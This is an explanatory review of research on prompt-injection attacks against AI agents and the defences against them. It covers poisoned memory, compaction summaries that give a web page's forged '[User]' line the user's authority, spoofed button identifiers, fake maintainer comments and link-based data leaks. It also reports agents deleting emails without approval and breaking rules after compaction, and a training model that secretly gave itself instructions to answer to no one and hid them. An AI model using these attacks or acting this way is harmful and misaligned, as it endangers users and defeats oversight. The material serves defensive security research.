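Louck described the system in TLA+, a language for specifying systems precisely enough that a program can examine every state they can reach. The specification has three memory slots, allows up to two sessions and requires two trusted confirmations. Its safety condition is that untrusted memory can lead to a consequential action only after those confirmations or a fresh approval from the user.

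The checker found violations when authority depended on a memory's content or on a derivation record that an attacker could break. One took only three steps: untrusted text entered memory, the agent paraphrased it, and then acted on it. It also found a violation when Louck stopped labelling memories with their origin as they were written. With the full defence, all 3,270 reachable states were safe.

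A small model can show that a rule fails, because one counterexample is enough. Showing that a rule is safe is harder, because a system with thousands of memories might fail in a way that a model with three slots can't. Louck therefore had the checker start from every state of the small model that met the safety condition and a few bookkeeping conditions, including states the system would never reach, and confirm that no single step broke those conditions. Louck then argues by hand that none of the steps depends on the number of memories or sessions. This argument is plausible, but the computer did not check it.

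The proof also assumes that, in the real system, the monitor labels every channel correctly, the attacker cannot fake the user's approval, and the confirming sources are independent. Louck tested the last assumption by letting the attacker control some of the trusted sources. The attack failed with one compromised source but succeeded in 67% of cases with two independent ones. Requiring three confirmations stopped it again.

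The proof assumes that the monitor can identify which memory supplied the account number in a payment, but this is difficult in practice. In one of Louck's supporting experiments, the software identified the source by matching text, and Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade this by disguising the value. A model could also assemble a number from fragments in several memories. The defence covers only actions, so an untrusted memory can still bias the agent's answers.

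In the main experiment, with eight models, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 84% of the time when the attacker's text entered memory directly and 68% of the time when it passed through one of the three laundering routes. With Louck's defence, no attacks succeeded in 192 trials of each type. A defence that scored content for trustworthiness stopped the direct attacks but none of the laundering attacks, and one based on derivation records let 47% of the laundering attacks through. Louck wrote the tested versions of the rival defences, so the published systems might perform differently.

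The defence allowed every legitimate action that the undefended agent took if two trusted sources confirmed it. When a legitimate action lacked that confirmation, the agent always had to ask the user. How often an agent has to ask depends on how much it relies on outside facts.

### How often the agent has to ask

In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) measured this in November with six recent models. Each model worked as a back-office assistant through five simulated runs of 60 sessions, with 150 planted memory items in total. Motwani compared an agent with no defence, one that showed the model a label on each memory, and one whose harness also enforced the labels. The version with enforcement drew on Louck's idea but relied on the user's approval instead of two trusted sources. The table shows how often a planted item later caused a wrong action.

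| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were almost enough for four of the models, but Llama 4 Maverick ignored them nearly every time it had only an untrusted memory to rely on. With enforcement, the result no longer depended on the model, except where the simulated user approved a bad request. The user did so one time in ten in the main test, and when Motwani raised this to half, Llama's rate rose from 5% to 15%. The planted texts were simple and weren't designed to get around the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better against the first two versions.

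With no attacker present, the agent completed between 89% and 100% of requests correctly without involving the user, depending on the model. Enforcement reduced this to 86% for all six models. The figure was the same for each because every fact from outside required one exchange with the user. The harness then stored the answer as the user's own statement, so an agent that deals with the same suppliers every month would ask less and less often.

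Showing labels without enforcing them was more annoying for users of the cautious models. The harness regularly merged memories about the same subject, and a merged entry took the lowest trust level of its parts. When it combined the user's answer with an older note from an email, the result was untrusted, so the model asked the user again. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed only 75% of requests without help in this version. The enforced version avoided this by never merging trusted and untrusted memories.

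Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer. If a real bookkeeper took the account number from the same email the agent used, the harness would save it as the user's own statement, and later payments to the attacker would go through without a question.

Source labels also help after an attack. At the end of each run, Motwani had the harness delete everything that came from the malicious documents. With labels, this removed all the planted items that the models had saved. Without labels, 67–93% of them remained because the agents' notes didn't record their sources. The deletion may also have removed useful memories, though Motwani did not measure this. The harness assigned sources by session, so a genuine fact from the same session would carry the same label.

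## Conversation summaries that turn a web page's words into the user's

Agents also write notes in the middle of a session, when the conversation gets too long. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can read at once. As a conversation approaches that limit, the harness compacts it by replacing the older messages with something shorter, usually a summary written by a model. If the summary is wrong about who wrote what, the agent can't easily correct it, because it no longer has the original messages.

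*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that a session can be compacted many times, and that agents often compact before they reach the limit because models become less reliable with very long inputs. The practice is common in coding agents. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of their source code, lists Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI among those that request a summary once a conversation passes a set length. Of the agents studied, only Gemini CLI checked the summary.

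### How a web page gets the user's label

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examines how coding agents prepare a conversation for the model that summarises it. The agent's harness stores each message as a separate object with a role field. Role-typed harnesses keep this structure when they send the conversation to the summariser. Flattening harnesses join all the messages into one string and mark each with a text label, such as "[User]".

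These labels are ordinary characters, and the flattening harnesses in the study did not escape them when they appeared in outside text. A web page can therefore contain a line that begins with the user's label. While the conversation keeps its structure, the role field marks that line as part of a tool result. After flattening, the line looks exactly like one the user typed.

Outside text can't forge the special tokens that mark roles in a chat template, but flattening the conversation into plain text replaces those tokens with labels that anyone can type. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, models misjudged the role of text even when it had the correct marker. Here, the harness removes that marker before the summariser reads the text.

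The summariser is prompted to record the user's decisions and constraints, so it can record the forged line as one of them without malfunctioning or obeying the attacker. The harness then puts the summary back into the conversation as a user message.

In one of Dabirsiaghi's recorded sessions, a scripted user asked pi, an open-source coding agent, why a project's tests were failing. The agent fetched a setup guide from a simulated attacker's server. One line in the guide was labeled as the user's and claimed the user had already approved the setup script. The agent read the script, raised several concerns and declined to run it. The user then triggered compaction.

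The new summary listed the forged approval among the user's constraints. It kept the agent's concerns about the script but added "the user has now approved running it". Two seconds after the user asked what was next, the agent started the script. In a matching session without the forged line, the agent asked for approval first.

### Nine coding agents

For the main comparison, Dabirsiaghi planted the same forged approval in conversations for nine harnesses. The summariser received each conversation in that harness's format, with that harness's summarisation prompt. Each harness was tested five times on each of three models, for 15 runs in total. A separate model judged whether each summary presented the approval as the user's own, and a model from another family agreed with it on all 18 sampled cases.

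| Harness | Format of the conversation | Approval attributed to the user |
|---|---|---|
| pi | Flattened | 15 of 15 |
| opencode | Flattened | 15 of 15 |
| Aider | Flattened | 15 of 15 |
| OpenHands | Flattened | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | Flattened | 13 of 15 |
| Codex | Role-typed | 0 of 15 |
| Gemini CLI | Role-typed | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen Code | Role-typed | 0 of 15 |
| Continue | Role-typed | 0 of 15 |

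The flattening harnesses attributed the approval to the user in 87–100% of runs, and the role-typed ones did so in none. Summaries from Codex and Continue, which are role-typed, often still included the attacker's command, but described it as part of a document.

The nine harnesses have different prompts, so the table alone can't show that flattening caused the difference. Another test kept the prompt the same and changed only the label. With pi's prompt, on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the summary attributed the approval to the user 87% of the time when the line had the forged label and 6% when the same words had none. Dabirsiaghi also ran Gemini CLI's prompt on flattened conversations, which it never receives in the real product. Without the prompt's rule against injected instructions, the rates were 79% with the label and 28% without it. The label was therefore the main cause, but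 the prompt affected how often unlabelled text was misattributed.

The choice of model seems to matter much less. A larger test of pi ran 72 trials on each of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, and the rates were 69%, 68% and 67%. These are lower than in the main comparison, probably because this test mixed labelled and unlabelled text. Conversation length made no difference either. In three runs at each of seven lengths, from about 2,800 to 908,000 tokens, pi's summary attributed the approval to the user every time.

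### Five compactions in a row

Dabirsiaghi tested whether a false approval fades as an agent summarises its own summaries, compacting 18 conversations five times each with pi's prompt. After every round, 72% of the summaries contained the approval and 67% attributed it to the user. None recorded where it had come from. The wording changed each time, so the model was not simply copying its earlier summary.

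With Gemini CLI's prompt, again on flattened conversations, the share of summaries that attributed the approval to the user varied between 50% and 61%, with no clear trend. The error probably persists because the first compaction discards the tool result that would expose the forgery, so later compactions have only the summary to work from.

Dabirsiaghi concludes that protecting the first compaction protects all later ones. That holds for text the agent has already read, but if the agent fetches another web page after the first compaction, the next one needs the same protection.

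### From a false memory to an action

A false approval in a summary does harm only if the agent acts on it. Dabirsiaghi first tested a restriction instead of an approval, by planting an instruction to leave a certain folder alone. A new agent received the summary and a task that required editing a file in that folder. In 48 trials of each kind, its plan avoided the file 92% of the time when the restriction came from tool output, 98% when the user had stated it, and 6% when there was no restriction. A code-review agent with such a restriction in its summary could skip a file that contains a backdoor.

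These trials scored plans, and some used flattened conversations for harnesses that normally keep roles typed. Other tests gave the agent a real command line in an isolated container. The agent was a simple program that ran GPT-5.6 Terra, had no approval prompts, and used summaries made by pi's method. The table shows how often it ran the attacker's command, with five runs for each figure.

| Conversation length | Forged approval in the summary as the user's | Ran it after a forged approval | Ran it after a real approval |
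|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 tokens | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not tested |
| 26,000 tokens | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 112,000 tokens | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | not tested |
| 263,000 tokens | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The agent never ran the command when there was no approval. It ran the command less often in long conversations, but the rate was the same for real and forged approvals, so it was not detecting the forgery. The approval seems to become a minor detail in the summary of a long conversation. A model rated the approval's prominence from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 5.0 at 26,000 tokens to 3.0 at 263,000.

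Five runs are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the agent ran the command in all ten shorter conversations and only four of the ten longer ones, a difference that would rarely occur by chance.

The other four flattening harnesses gave similar results in sessions of about 300,000 tokens. The agent ran the command in four of five runs with OpenHands, which shortens each entry before summarising, and in one of five with each of opencode, Cline and Aider. Dabirsiaghi made sure that the approval reached the summary in these runs, so they measure only how often the agent then ran the command.

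The most realistic test used the complete pi program with GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent refused to run the script before compaction but ran it afterwards in three of six poisoned sessions and none of five clean ones. This is weaker evidence than the staged tests, because if the forged line had no effect, all three of these sessions would still fall in the poisoned group by chance about 12% of the time.

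The comparison leaves out a sixth clean session because the agent ran the script before any compaction. Dabirsiaghi tried several wordings for the user's next message, and these figures come from the one that separated the groups most clearly. After a more urgent message, the agent ran the script in clean sessions too. The paper states in one place that the summaries in all three successes attributed the approval to the user, and in another that one of them did not.

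Sometimes an agent accepted the false memory and still refused to act. In one live session, the agent described the command as "previously approved" but declined to run it. A credential-stealing version of the script never ran, even when the summary contained the approval. Software outside the model can also block the action. By default, Codex runs commands without network access, so a script that has to be downloaded would fail whatever the agent believed. The pi agent, by contrast, has no permission prompts or sandbox.

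### The agent's own security check

In all six poisoned sessions, pi refused to run the script when it first read the guide. In about half of them, the summary kept the refusal and pi continued to refuse. In the others, the summary omitted the refusal or, as in the recorded example, reversed its conclusion.

Dabirsiaghi then tested how much protection a thorough check provides. Each conversation was about 112,000 tokens long and included a pre-written passage in which the agent inspected the script, listed specific problems and refused to run it. Across two OpenAI models, the agent ran the command in one of 40 conversations with forged text. In ten of the 40, the only forged text was the user's approval. The summary attributed that approval to the user in nine of the ten, but the agent did not run the command in any of them. The earlier test at this length included no such check, and the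 agent ran the command in two of five runs.

The summariser can check the agent's reasoning against the tool results in the same conversation, but it has nothing to check a user's approval against. Some forged passages imitated the agent's reasoning and included claims that the script was safe. In several summaries, the summariser described these claims as unsupported because they conflicted with what the real inspection had found.

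The scripted check was stronger than many real ones, so real checks would usually give less protection. Still, the result gives developers a reason to have agents write down why they refused something. A refusal with specific findings is more useful to the summariser than a bare "no", and it gives the agent grounds for caution after the original page is gone.

### When Claude refused to summarise

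Claude Opus 5 stopped the attack differently, through a content filter that refused in 10 of 18 runs when Dabirsiaghi asked the model to summarise openly malicious conversations. The GPT and GLM models did not refuse in any run. Because the refusals interrupted the sequence, Dabirsiaghi used only OpenAI models in the tests where an agent ran a command. It is therefore unknown whether Claude would have acted on a false approval.

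The refusal protects the user from a poisoned summary, but it leaves the harness without a summary, which an agent near its input limit needs to continue. If the harness sent the same conversation again, the session could get stuck, much as Claude did when its input contained Anthropic's test string for refusals. The harness needs another way to shorten the conversation, such as removing the suspicious tool result first.

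### Rules, escaping and typed roles

Gemini CLI's prompt tells the summariser to ignore instructions in the material it reads. Dabirsiaghi tested this rule on flattened conversations. It lowered the share of summaries that presented the web page's approval as the user's from 53% to 46% on Anthropic's model, from 83% to 62% on OpenAI's and from 86% to 60% on Zhipu's.

The rule mostly helped with text that had no forged label. On the Anthropic and OpenAI models together, it cut the rate from 28% to 3% for unlabelled text, but only from 79% to 69% for labelled text. A summariser can follow the rule by not obeying the forged line, but still mistakenly record it as something the user wanted.

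Escaping the labels deals with the cause and requires only a small change to one part of the program. Before flattening, the harness would alter anything in outside text that looks like a role label, so that only the harness could produce a real one. Dabirsiaghi expects this to reduce laundering to the rate for unlabelled text, which was 6% for pi. That figure comes from the test without labels, not from a harness with escaping, and the benefit would probably vary, since the rate was 28% for Gemini CLI's prompt without its rule.

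Keeping the roles typed had the best measured result, with no laundering in 60 runs, though that is too few to rule out a failure rate of a few per cent. Four products already work this way. The model at least receives the roles, but it still has to respect them, as in any other conversation.

### Checking the summary against what the user typed

A harness that flattens the conversation for the summariser still has the original messages in memory. Dabirsiaghi used them to check each statement that a summary attributed to the user. If the user's original messages didn't support a statement, the program kept the statement but relabelled it as having no known author, so a mistake would not remove useful information.

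The obvious version of this check accepts a statement only if the user typed exactly those words. It caught nearly all the forged approvals but also relabelled 72–100% of the legitimate statements. Exact matching fails because a good summary rewords and combines what people said. In the recorded session, the user wanted to "get the integration suite green" and the summary gave the goal as "Get the integration suite passing", which means the same thing but isn't an exact match.

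The working version relabels a statement if it is more similar to outside text than to anything the user typed, by at least a set margin. At the recommended setting, it caught 77% of the laundered approvals and relabelled 2% of legitimate statements. The most sensitive setting caught 82% and relabelled 9%, while the least sensitive caught 56% and relabelled none.

The false-alarm figures come from 324 statements in only four clean sessions. All the attacks were written before the check existed, and Dabirsiaghi expects it to do worse against an attacker who knows how it works. The check is better suited to backing up two other defences in the paper, escaping and typed roles, than to replacing them.

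Dabirsiaghi works at Pixee, a security company, and so has a professional interest in finding flaws like this one. The paper's code and data are public, so others can repeat the tests. Dabirsiaghi reported the problem to all five flattening projects before publication.

The tests leave out attacks that spread an instruction across several harmless-looking passages. *Safe to Check, Unsafe to Use*, a 2026 paper by Liu, Zhang and She, studies these attacks. As Dabirsiaghi describes them, the summariser joins innocent fragments into one malicious instruction. A filter that examines each passage before compaction would miss the instruction, because it doesn't exist until the summariser writes it. In the forged approvals, the harmful claim was complete from the start, and compaction changed only its apparent author.

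### When the whole summary counts as the user's message

Typed roles protect the summariser's input, but the harness must also assign a role to the summary. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the harness returned the summary to the conversation as a user message. Dabirsiaghi found no laundering of forged labels in Codex, but Codex's summaries can still carry an outsider's text into the user's role.

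This matters for security software that uses the user's request to decide what an agent may do. One such program, Progent, has a model turn the request into a list of permitted actions and blocks everything else. Suppose a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. The agent reads a transaction note containing an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. After compaction, the summary may list the blocked payment as unfinished work. If Progent treats the summary as the user's latest request, it can permit the payment it blocked earlier.

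Fei and colleagues tested this by giving Progent the same summaries in two positions. The new list of permissions named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases when the summary was in a user message, and in none of 28 when it was in a tool result. They had set Progent to write a new list for each request, which it doesn't normally do. But with a single list from the first request, agents completed only 7 of 60 follow-up tasks, compared with 41 when the list could change.

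Exact copying makes the problem worse. Claude Code's summarisation prompts include instructions to keep names, numbers and wording exactly as they are, which allows an attacker's account number to survive in the summary.

A small, older model summarising with the default prompt kept the attacker's account number in 26 of 40 banking cases, and Progent's new list included it in 11.

Newer models are better at pointing out planted instructions. Two recent GPT models marked the text as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. They rarely did so when the attacker's text contained only data. In one test, the user gave the agent their landlord's account number, and a forged notice stated a different one. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases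 when one model wrote them and 59% when another did, while permissions based on the user's own words never allowed it.

Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Consider any system that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it. Let *p*ₗ be the probability that it allows a payment to the account in a notice when a legitimate source wrote the notice, and *p*ₐ the probability when an attacker did. Let *P*ₗ and *P*ₐ be the probability distributions of everything the system reads in those two cases. Then

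*p*ₗ − *p*ₐ ≤ TV(*P*ₗ, *P*ₐ),

where TV is the total variation distance, a measure of how different two distributions are. It is zero if they are identical and one if no text could come from both. If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 90% of real notices, it must accept at least 80% of forged ones. A perfect imitation makes the distance zero, so the system accepts real and forged notices equally often. The fake invoice is difficult to stop for the same reason.

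In their remedy, the agent reads the summary, while the security software, Progent, receives only exact copies of the user's original messages. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives and later checks that the list of messages is complete and in order, and Progent permits nothing if this check fails.

In 40 test sessions with attacks, seven attacks succeeded when Progent read the summary. None succeeded with the new arrangement as long as the agent read the summary. The agent was GPT-4o mini, an old model, so the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to how current agents would perform. The defence also covers only what the user stated. If the user tells the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, the system still has to establish who wrote the notice.

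OpenAI has made a simpler change to Guardian, the part of Codex that reviews an agent's actions. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has treated summaries as the assistant's words. Fei and colleagues altered saved summaries to include a false request from the user. The earlier version of Guardian approved the resulting action in 5 of 33 cases and the new version in none.

### Mistakes without an attacker

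Summaries can also accidentally give text too much authority. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Code stopped a command that had timed out, and the summary recorded its partial output as a confirmed result. Later sessions accepted the result without checking it. Fei and colleagues mention a Codex user who reported that a summary had turned the assistant's plan into the user's authorisation.

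A model can also add its own instructions to a summary. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI report about a model in training that summarised its coding work and then added "additional instructions" telling itself that it did not answer to corporations or governments. It went back to the task without mentioning them and left them out of a later summary. OpenAI saw no change in its behaviour and described such cases as extremely rare.

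A summary can also make the opposite mistake and lose a genuine instruction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After a lot of other work, the user made a request that broke the rule. The models never carried out the request while the rule was in view, but after one compaction they did so in 30% of trials. For five of the models, Chen also checked whether each summary had kept the rule. These models broke the rule in none of the 90 trials where the summary had kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it had not.

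Other studies found the same pattern. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents overstepped their limits in 87% of trials when a shortened conversation omitted the limits and in none when it kept them. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent reviewing an inbox was told to delete nothing until the user approved. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30% of sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) gives a reason an agent can keep working well after losing its rules. The agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules may exist only in the conversation.

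Dabirsiaghi's forged approvals nearly always survived, while many of Chen's genuine rules did not. The tests differed, so this doesn't show that summarisers prefer forgeries, and in Dabirsiaghi's test with the restricted folder, the user's real instruction worked slightly better than the planted one. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, and when the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Chen's rules also had little to do with the work in progress, whereas the forged approval concerned the agent's unfinished task. An agent could lose a real prohibition and gain a false permission in the same conversation, but neither study tested both kinds of text together.

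An attacker can also cause a summary to omit a rule. Chen put a request in a tool result for the summariser to leave out the rule. GLM-5.1 then broke the rules in 22% of trials, compared with none after ordinary compaction.

In Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, the harness stores each rule separately and reinserts it word for word after every compaction. This used about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero on all seven models, with and without the attack. Agents still completed 99% of permitted actions in a test on three models, so pinning didn't make them overcautious. In other tests, reported in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), ordinary summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints, while a separate step to extract and pin them preserved most.

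Pinning was less reliable when a later message, forged to look like the operator's, cancelled the rule. In a test on three models, violations rose to 17%. The rate was 10% when the pinned text included a statement that nothing in the conversation could override it. Chen concludes that operators need a way to change rules outside the conversation.

The harness also has to check which rules are genuine before pinning them. If it took them from a flattened conversation, it could pin a forged approval and restore it after every compaction. Taking them from the original messages, with their roles intact, would avoid this.

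## Tool arguments and web addresses copied from untrusted pages

Text copied into a tool argument takes effect as soon as the tool runs, whereas text in a memory file or a summary has no effect until a model reads it again. Once an agent has copied a stranger's account number into a payment call, only the harness, the payment service or an alert user can still stop the transfer.

### Between the proposed call and the action

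Before running a tool call, a typical harness looks up the tool by name and checks the arguments against its schema, which specifies the values and types the tool accepts. The harness then runs the tool with the user's or the company's credentials, so the service receives a valid request from a known customer.

All of these steps can work correctly and the agent can still do what an attacker wants. In the invoice example, the user wanted a payment, the agent chose the right tool, and only the account number was wrong.

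An agent can also take a recipient or quantity from untrusted text. In one case from *MobileProbe* (2026), a security test for agents that operate phones, the user asks the agent to confirm a meeting by email. In a planted passage, the attacker claims that the sender's phone number has changed and asks for an extra confirmation by text message. If the attack works, the agent sends the email as requested and also texts the meeting time to the attacker. In another case, a promotional message in a product description leads the agent to order two sets of temporary tattoos when the user asked for one.

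### What three agent frameworks check

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026) examines the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company. All three control which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with the values the model has filled in, is authorised.

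LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the model's arguments. LangChain's callbacks let developers observe each call but don't reliably block one. Developers who want a person to approve calls have to add that step themselves. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the available actions and the access key's permissions. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, the customer and other details as the model wrote them. The audit did not cover Stripe's own servers, which may apply further checks.

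To demonstrate the gap, LangChain was given a pre-written call that changes a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran it, and the account changed in a simulated payment system. Because the call was pre-written, the test doesn't measure how often models make such calls. A companion benchmark of 27 models gives some idea of that. Its planted text presented the dangerous action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted an unauthorised call in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. The framing made a large difference for some models. GLM-4.7's rate was 28% with a crude request and 100% with the benchmark's framing.

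A framework's developers could reasonably reply that a general-purpose library can't know which accounts a business pays. The paper accepts that the policy has to come from the business, but wants the software to refuse a call when no policy covers it. Its remedy, ScopeGate, is an ordinary program that sits between the model and the tools. It allows a call only if

- the operator's policy lists the tool,
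- every restricted argument matches an approved value,
- any payment is a finite number between zero and a set ceiling, and
- the call has a code that prevents duplicate payments, where the policy requires one.

An error during the check also leads to a refusal. An early version tested only whether an amount was above the ceiling. NaN ("not a number") is never greater than anything, so it got through until the tests exposed the mistake. The corrected version refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that saw the reason for each refusal and could adapt.

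ScopeGate suits arguments with a short list of acceptable values. A company can list its suppliers' accounts, but not every sentence an agent may need to write in an email. A genuine new supplier also has to wait until someone adds the account.

### Text that imitates a button or a maintainer

An approved list would also do little against an argument that is valid but refers to the wrong thing. Choi and colleagues at Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the company Largosoft show how agent data injection produces such arguments.

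A web agent's harness usually converts each page into a plain list of buttons and text, and gives each item an identifier such as "ref_3". To click an item, the model copies its identifier into a tool call, and the harness looks up the corresponding item on the real page. An attacker can post a product review containing a line in the same format, which describes a "Read More" button with the identifier ref_3. On the real page, ref_3 is the "Buy Now" button. When a user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model tries to read more of them by copying ref_3 exactly into a tool call. The harness correctly matches ref_3 to "Buy Now" and buys the product.

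The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm the click but didn't specify which item it was about to click. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which used random identifiers that an attacker couldn't predict.

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were vulnerable to two related attacks. In one, a comment on GitHub contained what looked like a second comment, from a project maintainer, recommending a command. A user who told the agent to apply only the maintainer's fix would get the attacker's command instead. In the other, a pull request's description contained a fake record of a tool call returning harmless code, so the agent approved the request without reading the real code.

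All three agents asked for permission before running a command, but their requests repeated the model's mistaken account of events, so the user would read that a maintainer had recommended the command. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared.

Choi and colleagues also tested six models outside these products, with questions such as who wrote the first comment in a list. The table shows how often a model's answer contained the attacker's data for web pages in the list format described above.

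| Model | JSON | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 93% |

These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Escaping, which fixed the bank chatbot, gave little protection here because a language model interprets punctuation less strictly than a browser, which follows exact rules about which characters open a tag. The attacks on JSON used quotation marks that the tool had already escaped, but GPT-5.2 still treated them as the start of a new field 42% of the time, and 39% of the time when the attacker used dollar signs instead. Removing all such characters from outside text cut the attacks' success rate on JSON to 3% or less. It also reduced the share of ordinary questions the models answered correctly from 81–85%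 to 68–72%, because web addresses and file paths need some of those characters.

### Defences against forged data

To test complete agents, Choi and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Training had made GPT-5.2 very good at ignoring planted instructions. Without any added defence, an agent running the model followed them in 0.2% of 935 attacks, but it was deceived by forged data in 49% of 108 attacks.

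Detectors caught few of the attacks. Llama Prompt Guard 2, which looks for planted instructions, flagged none of the 108 data attacks. AlignmentCheck, which uses a model to judge whether an action fits the user's request, understandably let 94 through, since the agent was still doing what the user had asked. It flagged the other 14 for human review but gave the right reason for only one, so a reviewer might well have dismissed the rest.

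Three other defences did better, at varying cost.

| Defence | Data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 87% |
| Random codes in field names | 29% | 83% |
| Progent | 22% | 81% |
| CaMeL, strict version | 0% | 37% |

Random codes stop an attacker from forging a particular field, because the attacker can't guess its name, but the agent can still count a fake entry in a list, such as an extra transaction when the user asks for a total. Progent failed where its policies didn't restrict the forged argument. The strict version of CaMeL, which labels data by source and tracks those labels as the agent works, stopped every attack, but the agent then completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks.

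### Only addresses that have already appeared

Opening a web address can send information out, because the server receives the whole address. *Silent Egress* (2026) gives an example of a page whose hidden description tells the agent to "verify connectivity" by opening an address on the attacker's server with the user's API key at the end. The attacker then finds the key in the server's records, while the user sees only an ordinary page.

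Anthropic's defence against this relies on verbatim repetition. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for the tool that lets Claude read web pages, set out the rule as it stood in June 2026. The tool, web_fetch, could open an address only if it had already appeared in one of these places:

- a message from the user,
- the result of a tool that the developer runs,
- the results of an earlier web search or web fetch.

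Claude could not open an address that it had made up or that came from code running in Anthropic's own containers. Without the second restriction, Claude could have run a short program that printed a new address and then opened that address because it had appeared in the output.

The rule blocks the attack in *Silent Egress* because the attacker doesn't know the API key. The page can supply the first part of the address, but Claude would have to add the key, and the combined string has not appeared anywhere before. The check happens outside the model, so it doesn't matter how convincing the planted instruction is. If Claude miscopied a genuine address, the rule would block that request too, and the user wouldn't get the page, but nothing would leak.

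The permitted places can themselves contain untrusted text. In September 2025, Willison pointed out that many applications paste outside text into the user's message, so a link in a stranger's email can count as provided by the user. The same could happen to an address in a conversation summary that the harness returns as a user message. Results from the developer's own tools have a similar weakness, since a tool may repeat text that the model gave it. Anthropic now offers a setting that excludes addresses found only in those results.

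### Leaking information through permitted links

Willison (2026) describes a weakness that Ayush Paul reported in July 2026. Because web_fetch could open links from pages it had already fetched, an attacker's site could offer Claude a set of links and persuade it to choose among them according to what it knew about the user. Each address appeared in full on the page, so it passed the check. The attacker could then learn about the user by checking the server's records to see which links Claude had opened.

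If a page offers *n* links and each is equally likely to be chosen, the agent's choice reveals log₂ *n* bits. One choice among 32 links reveals five bits, slightly more than enough to identify an English letter. An agent that makes many such choices can reveal a name without composing an address. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer from Claude, which had access to memories of earlier conversations.

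Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and did not pay a reward. It then stopped web_fetch from following links in the pages it fetches. The change removes the attacker's easiest way to supply a set of links, but makes the tool less useful. If a user asks Claude to read a manual whose contents page links to each chapter, Claude now needs the chapter's address from the user or from a search.

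Claude can still choose among the addresses in search results. To exploit this, an attacker would have to get many pages into the results and get Claude to pick among them, which is harder than writing links on a single page. Anthropic warns in its documentation that some risk remains, and suggests turning the tool off, limiting the number of requests or restricting it to approved domains when leaks are a concern.

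An agent limited to approved domains can still leak files. By default, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could send requests only to certain domains, including Anthropic's own. In January 2026, Willison reported that the security firm PromptArmor had got around this restriction by planting an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent uploaded the user's files to an approved domain, where the attacker could collect them.

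### OpenAI's public index

OpenAI also relies on exact matches, but it compares addresses with an index built by its own web crawler. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), ChatGPT automatically opens an address only if it is already in that index. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has found is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If an address isn't in the index, ChatGPT either looks for another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

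The difference matters for a private link, such as a password-reset address in an email. Under the June version of Anthropic's rule, the link became permitted when a developer's tool returned the email. OpenAI's crawler would normally never have seen the link, so ChatGPT would not open it automatically. For the same reason, ChatGPT would not automatically open links that an attacker's page newly creates for each visitor.

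OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites, partly because many sites redirect visitors elsewhere. It also worried that frequent warnings would train people to click through them. Its own rule still produces some unnecessary warnings. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, some websites ask the company not to catalogue them, so users have to confirm every link to those sites.

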